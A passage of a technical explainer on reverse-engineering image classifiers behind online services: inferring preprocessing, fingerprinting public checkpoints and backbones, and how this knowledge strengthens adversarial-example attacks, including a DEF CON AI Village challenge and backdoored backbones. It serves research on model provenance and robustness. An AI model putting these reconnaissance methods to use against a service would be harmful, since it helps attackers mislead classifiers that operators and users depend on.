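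Next they pick a guess t̃ for the preprocessing. On their own computer, they run a program that changes random pixels in the original images, u₀ and u₁, by one level and keeps each change that doesn't affect the output of t̃. This produces a new pair, u₀′ and u₁′, with t̃(u₀′) = t̃(u₀) and t̃(u₁′) = t̃(u₁), which they send to the target.

If the guess is right, the network receives exactly the same inputs as before, so neither label can change. If it is wrong, some of the alterations usually reach the network, and because the original images are so close to the boundary, even a small disturbance is likely to flip at least one label. A single flip rules out the guess. If no label flips, the researchers repeat the test with new alterations until a wrong guess would have less than a one percent chance of passing every time.

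The method was tested on public ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, and its answers were checked against the models' published settings. Each experiment used ten randomly chosen models.

| Unknown step | Possibilities considered | Queries, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |
| Resizing | sizes and methods in common use | 48.7 ± 6.8 |
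| Central crop | any size | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| JPEG compression | quality 50 to 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |

The narrow version of the resizing test considered only seven sizes and two interpolation methods, or 14 combinations. Knowing the conventions of public models reduced the number of queries by more than a factor of ten. The results include query counts but no success rate, so they don't show how often the method fails. Ten models per experiment is also a small sample, and the number of queries needed for the wide resizing search varied greatly between them.

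### What the method must assume

The list of guesses must include the operator's actual preprocessing, which it may not if the operator uses an unusual library or custom resizing code. The investigator must also run each guess precisely enough to tell whether two outputs are identical, so the right method may not be enough if the library version is wrong.

More than one guess can pass the test. If the investigator guesses a crop of 240 pixels and the service really keeps 224, every altered pixel lies outside both crops and no label changes. More generally, a guess passes whenever the real preprocessing discards everything the guess discards. For crops, Sitawarin and colleagues use this property to run a binary search for the point where shrinking the guess begins to flip labels.

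The test cannot detect reversible steps such as normalisation or swapping the red and blue channels. These steps keep different inputs different, so they don't produce the collisions the method relies on. The investigator has to get those settings from the checkpoint's documentation, or try the alternatives while matching the service's scores to candidate models.

The target must also answer consistently, because a random crop or added noise could flip the labels of an unstable pair even when the guess is right. The paper assumes that the service accepts images of any size, and the procedure needs control over single brightness levels. If an app compresses every upload before sending it to the classifier, that compression is another step to identify. To handle several steps, the researchers identify the first while treating all later ones as part of the network, then move on to the next.

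On a poster about the same work, Sitawarin and colleagues describe a simpler check, which is to apply the guessed preprocessing to an image, submit the result and see whether the label stays the same. This works only if applying the preprocessing a second time changes nothing. Resizing to 256 pixels meets that condition, and so does cropping to 224, but the standard combination of the two does not, because the second pass would enlarge the finished 224-pixel image to 256 pixels and crop its edges again.

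### How much attacks depend on it

The researchers wanted to know the preprocessing so they could build adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. They studied attacks that use only the classifier's output labels and search for the smallest alteration that works. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Against a ResNet without preprocessing, a standard attack needed an average alteration of 3.7. When the target also preprocessed its images, the average rose to as much as 28.5. The paper's finding that such attacks are up to seven times less effective is based on this increase in size, not on a sevenfold fall in the success rate.

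An attack that ignores preprocessing wastes queries on changes that never reach the network. When images were cropped from 256 to 224 pixels, attacks unaware of the crop needed alterations about 8 to 16 percent larger, close to the 14 percent expected if they spread changes evenly over the whole image, including the pixels that the crop removes. Resizing from 1,024 pixels had a much greater effect. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, one attack needed an average alteration of 16.5 when unaware of the resizing and 3.7 when adapted to it. These experiments used a public ResNet-18 and up to 5,000 queries per image, so using a few hundred queries to identify the preprocessing would add little to the total for anyone planning many attacks.

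### Later work

Cakiroglu and colleagues have since worked out when a resizing method has blind spots of the kind described above. They examined 20 configurations of bicubic resizing. The 17 that shrink images by a whole-number factor all allowed patterns that fit within the 255 available brightness levels, and the three with fractional factors did not. They did this to test models that answer questions about pictures, and did not try to infer anyone's settings. The negative results cover only patterns that work on any image. The search by Sitawarin and colleagues can use collisions that depend on rounding in one particular image, so it may still work when the factor is fractional.

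A closer successor, *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), recovers preprocessing settings from vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. Many of these models cut the resized picture into square patches. The researchers show a model a grid of coloured cells and ask how many cells it has along each side. When the cell edges fall exactly between patches, each patch contains a single colour, so the edges are hard to detect and the model miscounts more often. Accuracy therefore dips at regular intervals as the cells grow.

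If the model keeps the original resolution, the interval equals the patch size. If it shrinks everything to a fixed size S, the researchers place the grid on a blank canvas of width L and measure the interval T again. With patch size P,

T = P × L / S, so S / P = L / T

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a canvas of 448 pixels gave an interval of 14, which implies 448/14 = 32 patches per side. The intervals for larger canvases fit the same ratio. A 448-pixel input with 14-pixel patches and a 512-pixel input with 16-pixel patches both have 32 patches per side, so the researchers also resized test images to each candidate size in advance and checked which size changed the answers least. The 512-pixel version matched the original answers more often than every other candidate, by 320 cases to 109 against the 448-pixel version.

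The method gave a patch size of 16 for the open model Qwen3-VL, which anyone can check against its published configuration. For closed models, the evidence is the consistency of the pattern. A full run took about 48,000 queries, but Hu and colleagues say the dips are already visible with a sixth as many, which cost roughly $10 to $50. Knowing the settings raised the success rate of an attack on GPT-4o from 78.5 to 86.5 percent.

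This approach does not need a complete list of candidate preprocessing chains, but it assumes that the service does not crop images and treats height and width alike. It recovers sizes but not the interpolation method or the decoder. It also requires a model that can count cells on request. The food service can only return one of 101 dish names, so the grid test does not apply to it directly, and the label-based method from 2023 still suits such a classifier better.

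## Recognising a public model deployed with little or no change

The food service may be running a checkpoint that someone else trained on the same 101 dishes and published. To check, an investigator can download public food classifiers, run the same photographs through them and compare their predictions with the service's. Identifying a model, or the model it was built from, by its outputs on chosen inputs is called fingerprinting. The public models available for comparison are the candidate set.

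*Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2023) distinguishes two tasks. In detection, the investigator suspects a particular model and tests whether the target is that model. In identification, the investigator has no suspect and tries to find out which candidate the target is. Both tasks are much easier when the candidate set is closed, meaning that it is certain to contain the exact target. When the set is open, the service may be running a model the investigator doesn't have, such as an altered version of a candidate.

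### Matching precise scores

Recognition is easiest when the service returns probabilities to many decimal places. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), a paper on adapting models behind commercial services, reviews several providers' interfaces and treats it as standard that customers see the probabilities but not the raw scores. The paper adds that hiding the raw scores makes a model harder to copy. Hiding them does little to prevent recognition, because the investigator can convert each candidate's scores into probabilities and compare those with the service's.

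A few photographs can be enough to identify the public model behind a service. Easy photographs are of little use, since most good classifiers give them a probability close to 1, so the test needs photographs for which the service's top probability is near neither 0 nor 1. If an unrelated model's probability for the same class were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it would land within 0.0001 of the service's figure about once in 5,000 tries. It would do so on three photographs in a row with a probability of 0.0002³, or 8 in a trillion. The results table of the timm library has 1,556 rows, according to *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), and even with that many candidates, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in 80 million. Real probabilities are not spread so evenly, and models trained on the same data tend to give related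 answers, but the margin is large.

A candidate whose probabilities nearly match the service's probably has the right weights and slightly wrong preprocessing, because a network's output usually changes gradually with its input. Suppose the service returns 0.612 for ramen and 0.241 for pho. A candidate that returns 0.598 and 0.250, with similarly small gaps on other photographs, fits this pattern, while one that returns 0.83 and 0.04 is probably a different model. The investigator can then vary the near match's decoder, resizing, crop and normalisation, and keep whichever changes shrink the gap. This also identifies the normalisation and the order of the colour channels, which the label-based test by Sitawarin and colleagues cannot detect. If no combination reduces the gap to rounding error, the operator may have altered the weights slightly, for instance by quantizing them.

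Some operators divide every score by a constant τ before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more or less extreme. For any two classes,

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / τ

so the service's log ratios are the same multiple of the candidate's on every photograph. One ratio gives τ, and the others test the match.

In "Granny", a challenge in a 2023 competition run by the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON, contestants had to alter a photograph of a wolf so that a hidden classifier labelled it a Granny Smith apple. The instructions mentioned MobileNetV2 but did not supply the weights. *defcon-ai-ctf-2023*, a set of solutions by ir2718, who came 21st of 1,344 contestants, describes trying one TensorFlow checkpoint and two from PyTorch. With the right preprocessing, the PyTorch checkpoint named IMAGENET1K_V2 gave probabilities within about 0.0001 of the hidden classifier's.

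On a later copy of the challenge, the service gave "timber wolf" a probability of 0.2857570 for the supplied photograph. The same checkpoint gave 0.2857572 after the photograph was resized to 256 pixels and cropped to 224, sizes found by trial and error. A difference that small is typical of rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. Altered pictures made with the downloaded model also solved the challenge, but this is weaker evidence of a match than the probabilities, because pictures that mislead one network often mislead others. The challenge was easier than most real cases because the instructions revealed the architecture, leaving only a handful of checkpoints to try.

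### Eliminating candidates with labels alone

Maho and colleagues study services that return the names of the top one, three or five classes without probabilities. They use unaltered photographs. Before sending any queries, the investigator runs every candidate model on a large collection of photographs and stores the answers. The table shows a small example with four candidates and three photographs.

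| Candidate | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ramen | ramen | gyoza |
| B | ramen | ramen | ramen |
| C | ramen | pho | gyoza |
| D | pho | pho | pho |

The investigator picks the photograph that is expected to leave the fewest candidates. If n candidates remain, all equally likely, and n_y of them give answer y, the expected number left after the query is

s = Σ n_y² / n

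Photograph 1 divides the candidates three to one, so s = (9 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Photograph 2 divides them two and two, which gives 2. Photograph 3 gives (4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, so the investigator sends that one. If the service returns "ramen" or "pho", only one candidate remains, B or D. If it returns "gyoza", A and C remain. Photograph 2 can separate them, unlike photograph 1, and the label "pho" identifies C.

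For detection, the investigator looks for photographs on which few rivals share the suspect's answer. If the suspect is C, two rivals share its answer on photograph 1 but only one does on each of the others, so photograph 2 is a reasonable start. The answer "ramen" would rule out C immediately, while "pho" would leave C and D, which photograph 3 can separate. The procedure stops when no rivals are left, when the suspect is eliminated, or when no photograph can separate the remaining models.

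This method chooses the query that looks best at each step, which does not guarantee the shortest sequence, but it worked quickly in tests. Maho and colleagues started with 35 public ImageNet classifiers and made 1,046 variants of them, using ten kinds of change. Some changed the input, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or reducing the number of brightness levels. Others changed the network, by fine-tuning it, lowering its numeric precision or pruning it (removing some of its weights). Randomised smoothing adds noise to several copies of a picture and combines the resulting labels. A variant qualified only if it lost less than 15 percent of the original's accuracy. Each original and its variants formed a family.

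With all 1,081 models in a closed candidate set, successful detection usually took one query and never more than three. Identification took at most five. The method always found the right family, though it sometimes failed to distinguish two variants of the same original. When the service returned its top five classes, one query identified 90 percent of the families. When it returned only the top label, one query was rarely enough, because a single photograph could separate 35 families only if they gave it 35 different labels, at least 34 of them wrong. Such photographs are rare or nonexistent when every model is more than 70 percent accurate.

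The average number of queries grew roughly linearly with the number of candidates, by about 0.002 for each additional single model with top-1 labels. At that rate, going from 1,081 candidates to the 1,556 in timm's table would add about one query. This assumes the extra models are no harder to tell apart than those tested, which may be optimistic because public libraries often hold several checkpoints of the same architecture.

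A more serious weakness is that a single unexpected label permanently eliminates the right model. If a resizing mismatch changes 2 percent of labels, the chance that it changes at least one of five answers is about 10 percent. The true risk is probably higher, because the method chooses photographs on which models disagree, and small changes are more likely to flip their labels. In the experiment, the candidate set included the variants with altered inputs, so the investigator already had their exact answers.

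### Measuring the distance to an altered model

If the operator may have altered the model in an unknown way, the investigator needs a method that tolerates some disagreement between its answers and the public model's. Maho and colleagues treat an altered model as a noisy copy whose answers still depend statistically on the original's. They assume that unrelated models give independent answers, and they use a measure from information theory to quantify the dependence.

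For top-1 labels, the method records only whether each model is right or wrong on each photograph. Let Y be the candidate's result and Z the target's, and let P be the observed frequencies over all the queries. The mutual information, which measures how much one result tells an observer about the other, is

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

The joint entropy, which measures how much the pair of results varies, is

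H(Z, Y) = −Σ P(z, y) log P(z, y)

The sums run over the four combinations of right and wrong. The distance between the models is then

D = 1 − I(Z; Y) / H(Z, Y)

The distance is 0 when the candidate's result on a photograph always determines the target's, as when both run the same model, and 1 when the two results are statistically independent. The distance would also be 0 if the target were right exactly when the candidate was wrong, but no realistic pair of classifiers behaves like that. The next table gives the distance for four possible outcomes on 100 photographs when each model is right on 30.

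| Both right | Both wrong | Only candidate right | Only target right | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 | 69 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 65 | 5 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 49 | 21 | 21 | 1 |

The distance rises quickly as agreement falls. Two models that are both right or both wrong on 90 of the 100 photographs are already 0.68 apart, partly because unrelated models would be expected to match on 58. Like the κ score used by Geirhos and colleagues, D depends only on these four counts, not on which wrong dish a model predicts.

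When a service returns the top three or five classes, the method records the position of the correct class, or zero if it is missing. If the investigator has no correct labels, they can use the most common answer among the candidates instead.

The investigator declares a match if D falls below a threshold, which they set by measuring distances between models known to be unrelated. Maho and colleagues chose thresholds that wrongly matched 5 percent of such pairs. They tested all 1,081 models against each of the 35 originals, which gave 1,081 matching pairs and 36,754 unrelated pairs. The table shows the share of matching pairs found with 100 queries and top-1 labels for each way of choosing the photographs.

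| Photographs | True positive rate |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 79.4% |
| Half misclassified by the suspected model | 89.2% |
| 70 percent misclassified by the suspected model | 91.1% |
| Those on which the candidates disagree most | 95.2% |

These figures come from the preprint, which divided the mutual information by the smaller of the two models' separate entropies instead of their joint entropy. In the journal version, the rate reached 95 percent after 150 queries with the 70 percent mixture. Easy photographs contribute little because nearly every model gets them right. Very difficult ones can also be poor choices because an altered model's answers to them may be almost random.

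Longer answers gave no advantage over top-1 labels when there were few queries. Top-5 answers require estimates of 36 frequencies instead of four, and 100 photographs are not many for that. With around 500 queries, top-1, top-3 and top-5 answers gave about the same results.

The choice of reference model also matters. In the preprint's tests, comparing the target with the family's original gave a top-1 detection rate of 91.1 percent, but using the variant farthest from the original as the reference reduced it to 28.4 percent. The high rate with the original is encouraging for an investigator, who can download that model but usually cannot know how the operator altered it.

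A 5 percent false positive rate is tolerable for testing one suspect but not for searching a large library. Separate tests of 1,555 unrelated candidates would produce about 78 false matches on average. The investigator therefore picks the candidate with the smallest distance and abstains if that distance is above a threshold. Maho and colleagues tested this by repeatedly hiding five of the 35 originals from the investigator, and set the threshold so that variants of the hidden models were wrongly identified 5 percent of the time. When the original was available, the method made no incorrect identifications after 200 queries but still abstained in about 10 percent of cases. Without a threshold, it found the right family 94.7 percent of the time with 100 queries and 99.1 percent with 500, but it would also have named a family for every target whose original was missing.

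### When the assumptions fail

An investigator can compare labels directly only if the target and the candidates have the same classes. Maho and colleagues believe that fingerprinting is impossible between models that perform different tasks if the service returns only its top classes, so they exclude models whose developers replaced the head to handle new classes. Those models need the methods described in the next section. Merged or renamed classes are a smaller obstacle. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* gets broad object labels from ImageNet classifiers by adding up the probabilities of the classes that belong to each object. An investigator who works out how a service groups its classes can do the same with every candidate.

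Unrelated models' mistakes on ordinary photographs are not independent, as the experiments on shared errors described earlier suggest. Maho and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of their models. With randomly chosen photographs, unrelated models were rarely at a distance of 1, the value independence would imply. The distances moved closer to 1 when the researchers used the photographs on which the models disagreed most.

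Medical images provide a more extreme case. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 images of skin lesions that every model tested misclassified in the same way. Had errors been spread evenly across the images, all the models would have misclassified about three at most. The paper suggests that the images may be inherently ambiguous, or that the models share training data and architectures. Either way, someone investigating a skin-lesion service could mistake this overlap for common ancestry. The investigator needs to set the threshold using unrelated models trained for the same task, because one calibrated on ImageNet may be far too lenient.

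Shared pretraining can cause the same problem. *Holmes* (2025) tested dataset inference, an existing method for detecting stolen models, on a VGG16 and a ResNet18. Both started from ImageNet weights but were fine-tuned on different data. The method wrongly flagged each as stolen from the other. Such errors matter even more when someone uses similarity as evidence of copying, which a later section covers.

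Finally, the target's ancestor may be missing from the candidate set. The 2023 test used only 35 originals, while timm has 1,556 entries and is only one library. An operator may also have trained its own network. Elimination can then leave a single candidate that is wrong. In the four-candidate example, a private model that answered "gyoza" and then "pho" would be identified as C. The remedy is to keep querying the last candidate with new photographs, because an accidental match will soon disagree with the target. If every candidate is eliminated, the ancestor may be missing or the preprocessing may be wrong.

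A target may go unrecognised even when its ancestor is in the set. Maho and colleagues show that there is no useful theoretical limit on how far an altered model can be from its original, even if both remain accurate. Their method also needs mistakes to compare, so it cannot handle a target that makes almost none.

### Earlier and later methods

Early work tried to infer what kind of network a service used, not which checkpoint. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) trained a classifier that takes a model's answers as input and predicts properties of the model. The experiment used 19 public ImageNet networks from five architecture families, such as ResNet and VGG, and repeatedly held out one network per family for testing. The method identified the right family 90.4 percent of the time with 100 queries and 94.8 percent with 1,000, compared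 with 20 percent for guessing.

This approach can work on a checkpoint that the investigator has never seen, but it identifies only the architecture, not the weights. It also works much better with detailed output. In a larger experiment on digit classifiers, Oh and colleagues predicted 12 properties with an average accuracy of 73.4 percent from probabilities and 39.5 percent from top-1 labels, compared with 34.9 percent for guessing. Good classifiers mostly agree on the top digit, so that digit gives little information about how they differ. Researchers continue to study architecture inference, and *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) still defines it as a choice from a known set of architectures.

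Most later fingerprinting research addresses owners who suspect a competitor has stolen their model. The same methods apply here, with the public candidate in place of the owner's model and the service in place of the suspected copy. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) finds inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where models tend to differ, and checks whether the suspected copy gives the same labels as the owner's model. In the comparison by Maho and colleagues, it detected 66.9 percent of variants with 100 queries, fewer than even randomly chosen photographs did. It performed particularly poorly against randomised smoothing, because noise disturbs answers near a boundary.

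In *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues found that an even simpler method performs about as well as the best existing ones. It selects photographs that the original model misclassifies and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. This probably works because an independently trained model is less likely to repeat the original's mistakes than its correct answers. If photographs were independent, such a model would match the original on all ten of a random set of photographs 19 percent of the time, but on all ten of a set that the original misclassified only 0.25 percent of the time, at the rates Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

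Godinot and colleagues compared methods on two existing benchmarks, which use flower and dog photographs and CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the methods' true positive rates with 100 queries and a 5 percent false positive rate.

| How the copy was made | Original's mistakes | *IPGuard* | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantized | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
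| Pruned | 91% | 94% | 71% |
| Trained on the original's probabilities | 78% | 64% | 46% |
| Trained on the original's labels | 46% | 12% | 7% |

The first four rows cover recognising a public checkpoint, and most of these cases are solved on these benchmarks. The last two cover surrogates, which have new weights and are much harder to trace. Godinot and colleagues warn that the benchmarks are too easy because the unrelated models in them are often plainly different from the originals. They also stress that fingerprinting offers no theoretical guarantee against false alarms. A method with a perfect score might therefore still fail to separate two ResNet-50 checkpoints trained on the same photographs with slightly different recipes.

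*FIT-Print* (2025), which aims to prevent false claims of ownership, distinguishes methods that use specially made inputs to provoke characteristic errors from methods that compare models' outputs more broadly. The specially made inputs that are most specific to a model tend to stop working when someone modifies it. In *IrisFP* (2026), Geng, Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by placing inputs near the point where all the class regions meet. They adjust an image until the model gives one chosen class a probability of 1/C + τ, where C is the number of classes and τ is a small constant, and splits the rest equally among the others. With 101 dishes and τ = 0.1, the chosen dish gets about 11 percent and every other dish about 0.9 percent. The chosen class has a clear lead over each rival, so modest changes to the model are less likely to overturn it.

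Geng and colleagues then make several slightly different versions of each image, aimed at different classes, and test each group of versions on two sets of reference models, one derived from the original model and the other trained independently. They keep the groups that best separate the two sets, give each group its own threshold, and report better results than earlier methods. However, the method depends on subtle pixel changes, which a service could remove by resizing or compressing an outsider's images, a problem that affects ordinary photographs less.

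*SDBF Steep Decision Boundary Fingerprinting* (2025) and *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) belong to a related line of work on finding inputs whose labels change if the model is modified even slightly. A model's owner can use these inputs to check whether a hosting company has tampered with the model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* describes how a host that recognises the test inputs can cheat by answering them with the original model and using the modified one for all other queries.

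## Recognising a public backbone under a private head

If the food service matches no published food classifier, its operator may still have trained a private head on a public backbone. Comparing labels can't settle this, because most of a public ResNet-50's predictions have no counterpart among the 101 dishes. ImageNet's classes include "soup bowl", for example, but not "ramen" or "pho". Agreement on a shared class such as pizza is weak evidence, since any good food classifier recognises pizza. In *ModelDiff* (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues tried a standard fingerprint based on matching labels and could not apply it to any model whose developer had switched to new classes.

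A service's answers can reveal its public backbone even when the head is private, because the head receives only the backbone's features. If g is the backbone and h is the head, the service computes h(g(x)), so two images with g(x) = g(x′) must get the same answer for any h. Many such pairs exist because backbones turn each image into far fewer numbers. Two images that share features in one backbone usually have different features in another, so comparing the service's answers to such pairs can reveal which backbone it uses. Sitawarin and colleagues used the same principle to identify preprocessing.

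### Pairs of images with matching features

Chen and colleagues built a test on this idea that needs only top-1 labels, whereas a 2018 method by Bolun Wang and colleagues needs probabilities. For each candidate backbone, the investigator takes an ordinary photograph x and searches for a second image x′ that minimises

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

which is the straight-line distance between the two lists of features. Every pixel must stay between 0 and 255, so the method writes the image as

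x′ = (255/2) × (tanh(w) + 1)

and adjusts w instead. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so w can take any value. The search starts from w = 0, a uniform grey image, and takes 30,000 steps, using the backbone's weights to calculate how each pixel should change. The result tends to look like an abstract, noisy pattern, not like the photograph.

The features never match perfectly, partly because pixels must be whole numbers. The investigator therefore checks that the original public classifier gives both images the same label, and replaces any pair that fails. The investigator does all of this on their own computer and can use the finished pairs on any number of services.

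The investigator then sends both images of each pair to the service and counts the pairs that get matching labels. A pair counts if both images come back as "ramen", even if the photograph shows an aeroplane. The candidate with the highest share of matches wins, unless that share is below

τ = max(1.5/c, 0.3)

where c is the number of classes. In that case the answer is "none of these". A classifier that picked labels evenly at random would match on 1/c of the pairs, and the first term is 50 percent higher than that. For 101 dishes it is only 0.015, so the 0.3 floor applies. Chen and colleagues chose the floor by training extra classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and repeatedly withholding about half of the candidates.

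### Results with seven candidates

The candidate set consisted of seven ImageNet backbones: DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, ResNet18, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Chen and colleagues froze each backbone and trained heads for six tasks, which ranged from cat-versus-dog classification to sorting photographs into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They used three head designs for each combination of backbone and task, producing 126 targets.

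| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Targets identified (of 126) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 |
| 2 | 28 | 77 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 |
| 50 | 700 | 126 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 126 |

The two AlexNets shared an architecture but came from different organisations, so the method can distinguish checkpoints as well as architectures, at least in that one case.

This method needs new queries for every candidate, unlike elimination with ordinary photographs. Ten pairs for each of the 1,556 entries in timm's table would take 31,120 queries, although reusing the same photographs for every candidate would avoid nearly half of them. An investigator would probably start with the most popular backbones. The experiments also assume that the investigator knows the service's preprocessing. As with *IrisFP*, a different crop or resizing method could disturb the pattern in the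 second image of each pair.

The method was less reliable when the right answer was "none of these". Chen and colleagues built 18 targets on GoogLeNet, which was not in the candidate set, and the method wrongly named a candidate for 5 of them. It made the same error for 5 of 36 targets trained from scratch, for a total of 10 errors in 54 cases (19 percent).

Targets with few classes are especially prone to such errors. The researchers sent pairs made for VGG19 to three cat-and-dog classifiers built on VGG16, and 66, 76 and 86 percent of the pairs matched. The threshold for two classes is 75 percent, so if VGG16 had been missing from the candidate set, the method would have named the wrong backbone for at least two of the three targets. On the corresponding CIFAR-100 classifiers, only 13, 4 and 8 percent matched. The food service has 101 dishes, so it is closer to the CIFAR-100 case.

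### False matches and the statistical test

Even with ten classes, the wrong backbone can produce many matches. One digit classifier built on VGG19 gave matching labels to 86 percent of the pairs made for AlexNet. Chen and colleagues suggest that a classifier may put most images it can't recognise into a single class, so that two meaningless patterns get the same label even if their features are very different.

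The choice of starting images affects how often this happens. When the researchers started from random pixels instead of photographs, the targets often put nearly every image in one class, and the method identified only 82 of 126 targets with 100 pairs. Images that resemble the target's own training data produce more varied labels. Handwritten digits worked well on digit classifiers, and photographs of many different dishes would be a sensible choice for the food service.

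To guard against false matches, Chen and colleagues discard every match on the most common matching label and count the rest. If 40 of 100 pairs match, 30 of them as "ramen", ten informative matches remain. The researchers then ask whether a classifier that assigns labels at random could have produced them. Let p₁ be the frequency of its most common label and p₂ that of the next. Since p₂ ≤ p₁ and p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1, p₂ is at most 1/2. Each informative match therefore has a probability of at most 1/2, and K of them have a probability of at most

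(1/2)ᴷ

Seven matches bring this to 0.8 percent, so the test requires seven at the 1 percent level.

This calculation is weaker than it looks because it bounds the probability of one exact sequence of answers, and every long sequence is improbable, as any particular run of 100 coin tosses is. A target that chose between two classes at random with equal probability would match on about 50 of 100 pairs, about 25 on each label, and would pass the test almost every time. The threshold τ would still reject it, because 50 percent is less than 75. But a ten-class target that answered at random, choosing one label half the time and another 30 percent of the time, would match on about 34 of 100 pairs, nine or ten of them informative, and would often pass both checks. A sound test would compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance from the target's label frequencies.

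The seven-match rule worked as a filter for uninformative results. Of the 126 identifications based on random pixels, 41 passed, and all 41 were correct. With 100 pairs based on photographs, all 126 passed and were correct. But the right backbone was in the candidate set in all of these trials, so they don't show whether the rule would have prevented the ten wrong attributions. Even a corrected version would only rule out random answers, and a closely related backbone can produce matches that aren't random, because it can give similar features to both images of a pair.

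### When the operator changes the backbone

An operator can drop the last layers of a public backbone before adding a head. Chen and colleagues split each network into blocks at its pooling layers, which shrink the grid of values passing through the network, and removed blocks from the end. When the investigator did not know how many blocks remained, the method identified all 126 targets with one block missing, but only 83 with two missing.

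Early layers respond to edges and textures, which most image networks detect in similar ways. An image that matches a photograph's early features must reproduce much of its visible detail, so other backbones also tend to treat the two alike. If the image matched the input itself, it would be a copy of the photograph, and every classifier would give both the same label.

Fine-tuning weakens the test because it changes the backbone's features, while the investigator's pairs still match those of the public version. Accuracy generally fell as Chen and colleagues retrained more blocks, though not steadily. They used a learning rate of 0.001 when retraining up to three blocks and 0.00001 for four or five, so each weight moved less in the runs with four or five blocks, and identification sometimes became easier again. How far the weights have moved probably matters more than how many layers the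 operator has trained.

ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 lost more of their lead over rival candidates than AlexNet and the VGG networks did. Chen and colleagues suspect batch normalisation, which those three networks use between layers. For each incoming value v, it computes

y = γ × (v − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are trained weights, and μ and σ are running averages of the mean and standard deviation of the values seen in training. Photographs of food can have different averages from ImageNet pictures, so training on them shifts μ and σ and alters the features throughout the network. In PyTorch, this happens even with frozen weights if the developer leaves the layer in training mode. The explanation is plausible, and it would apply to the food service's ResNet-50, but the researchers did not test it by holding μ and σ fixed.

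*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on three photograph collections. It measured how often a model derived from the original scored higher than an independent one; guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 100 percent after the milder changes, fine-tuning and pruning, but 41 to 63 percent after distillation, which trains a new network on the original's outputs. The fine-tuning used the original task, so the averages in batch normalisation probably shifted little. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works when an operator moves a backbone from ImageNet to food.

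Geng and colleagues also study developers who keep a classifier's backbone but turn it into an object detector or a program that labels every pixel. They alter photographs in groups of ten so that the original model gives similar answers within each group and unrelated models don't. They then list the classes a suspect model finds in each photograph and measure how consistent the lists are within each group. This measure ranked derived models above independent ones at least 98 percent of the time when the original was a classifier. The classes stayed the same in every experiment, so the method hasn't been tested on a private head with new classes.

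Closely related backbones are the hardest to tell apart. Chen and colleagues took three clean backbones and retrained a copy of each to contain a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular pattern in the image. They built targets on both the clean and backdoored versions and put all six backbones in the candidate set. The method correctly identified the backbone of 19 of the 27 backdoored targets and 15 of the 27 clean ones. That is 34 correct out of 54, compared with an average of 27 for an investigator who always recognised the architecture and guessed between its two versions. Public hubs hold many fine-tuned copies of popular checkpoints, so an investigator may find the right family of backbones but not the exact checkpoint.

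### Comparing distances instead of labels

Services that return probabilities allow a different comparison. Li and colleagues also use pairs of images, but theirs are meant to produce different outputs. Each pair contains an ordinary photograph and a slightly altered copy. They choose the alterations to change the candidate's output as much as possible and to produce a wide variety of outputs across the altered images.

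For each pair, they calculate how far a model's output moves:

vᵢ = 1 − cos(F(xᵢ), F(xᵢ′))

Here F(x) is the model's full list of outputs, and cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists are proportional. With 100 pairs, every model gets a list of 100 distances, however many classes it has. The similarity between two models is the cosine similarity of their lists of distances. Suppose a candidate's distances on three pairs are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. A target with distances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a similarity of 0.998 to the candidate, and one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 has a similarity of 0.64. The investigator sets the threshold at the highest similarity measured between models known to be unrelated. If a service returned only top-1 labels, every distance would be either 0 or 1, and the pattern would be much coarser.

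Li and colleagues tested this on 144 pairs of related models, all descended from a ResNet18 or a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet and adapted to recognise 102 kinds of flower or 120 breeds of dog. A comparison counted as correct if the related pair scored higher than all 71 unrelated pairs used as references. The method was correct for 132 pairs, or 91.7 percent. It was correct for all 12 models compared directly with their public ancestors, including four models in which every layer had been retrained. All 12 failures involved surrogates with a different architecture from the original.

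These results are better than those of Chen and colleagues for fine-tuned backbones, but the test was easier. It used only two public ancestors, with very different designs, so it did not show whether the method can separate two ResNet18 checkpoints trained on the same photographs. It also included only convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet and MobileNet. The similarity score is symmetrical, so it can't show which of two models came first.

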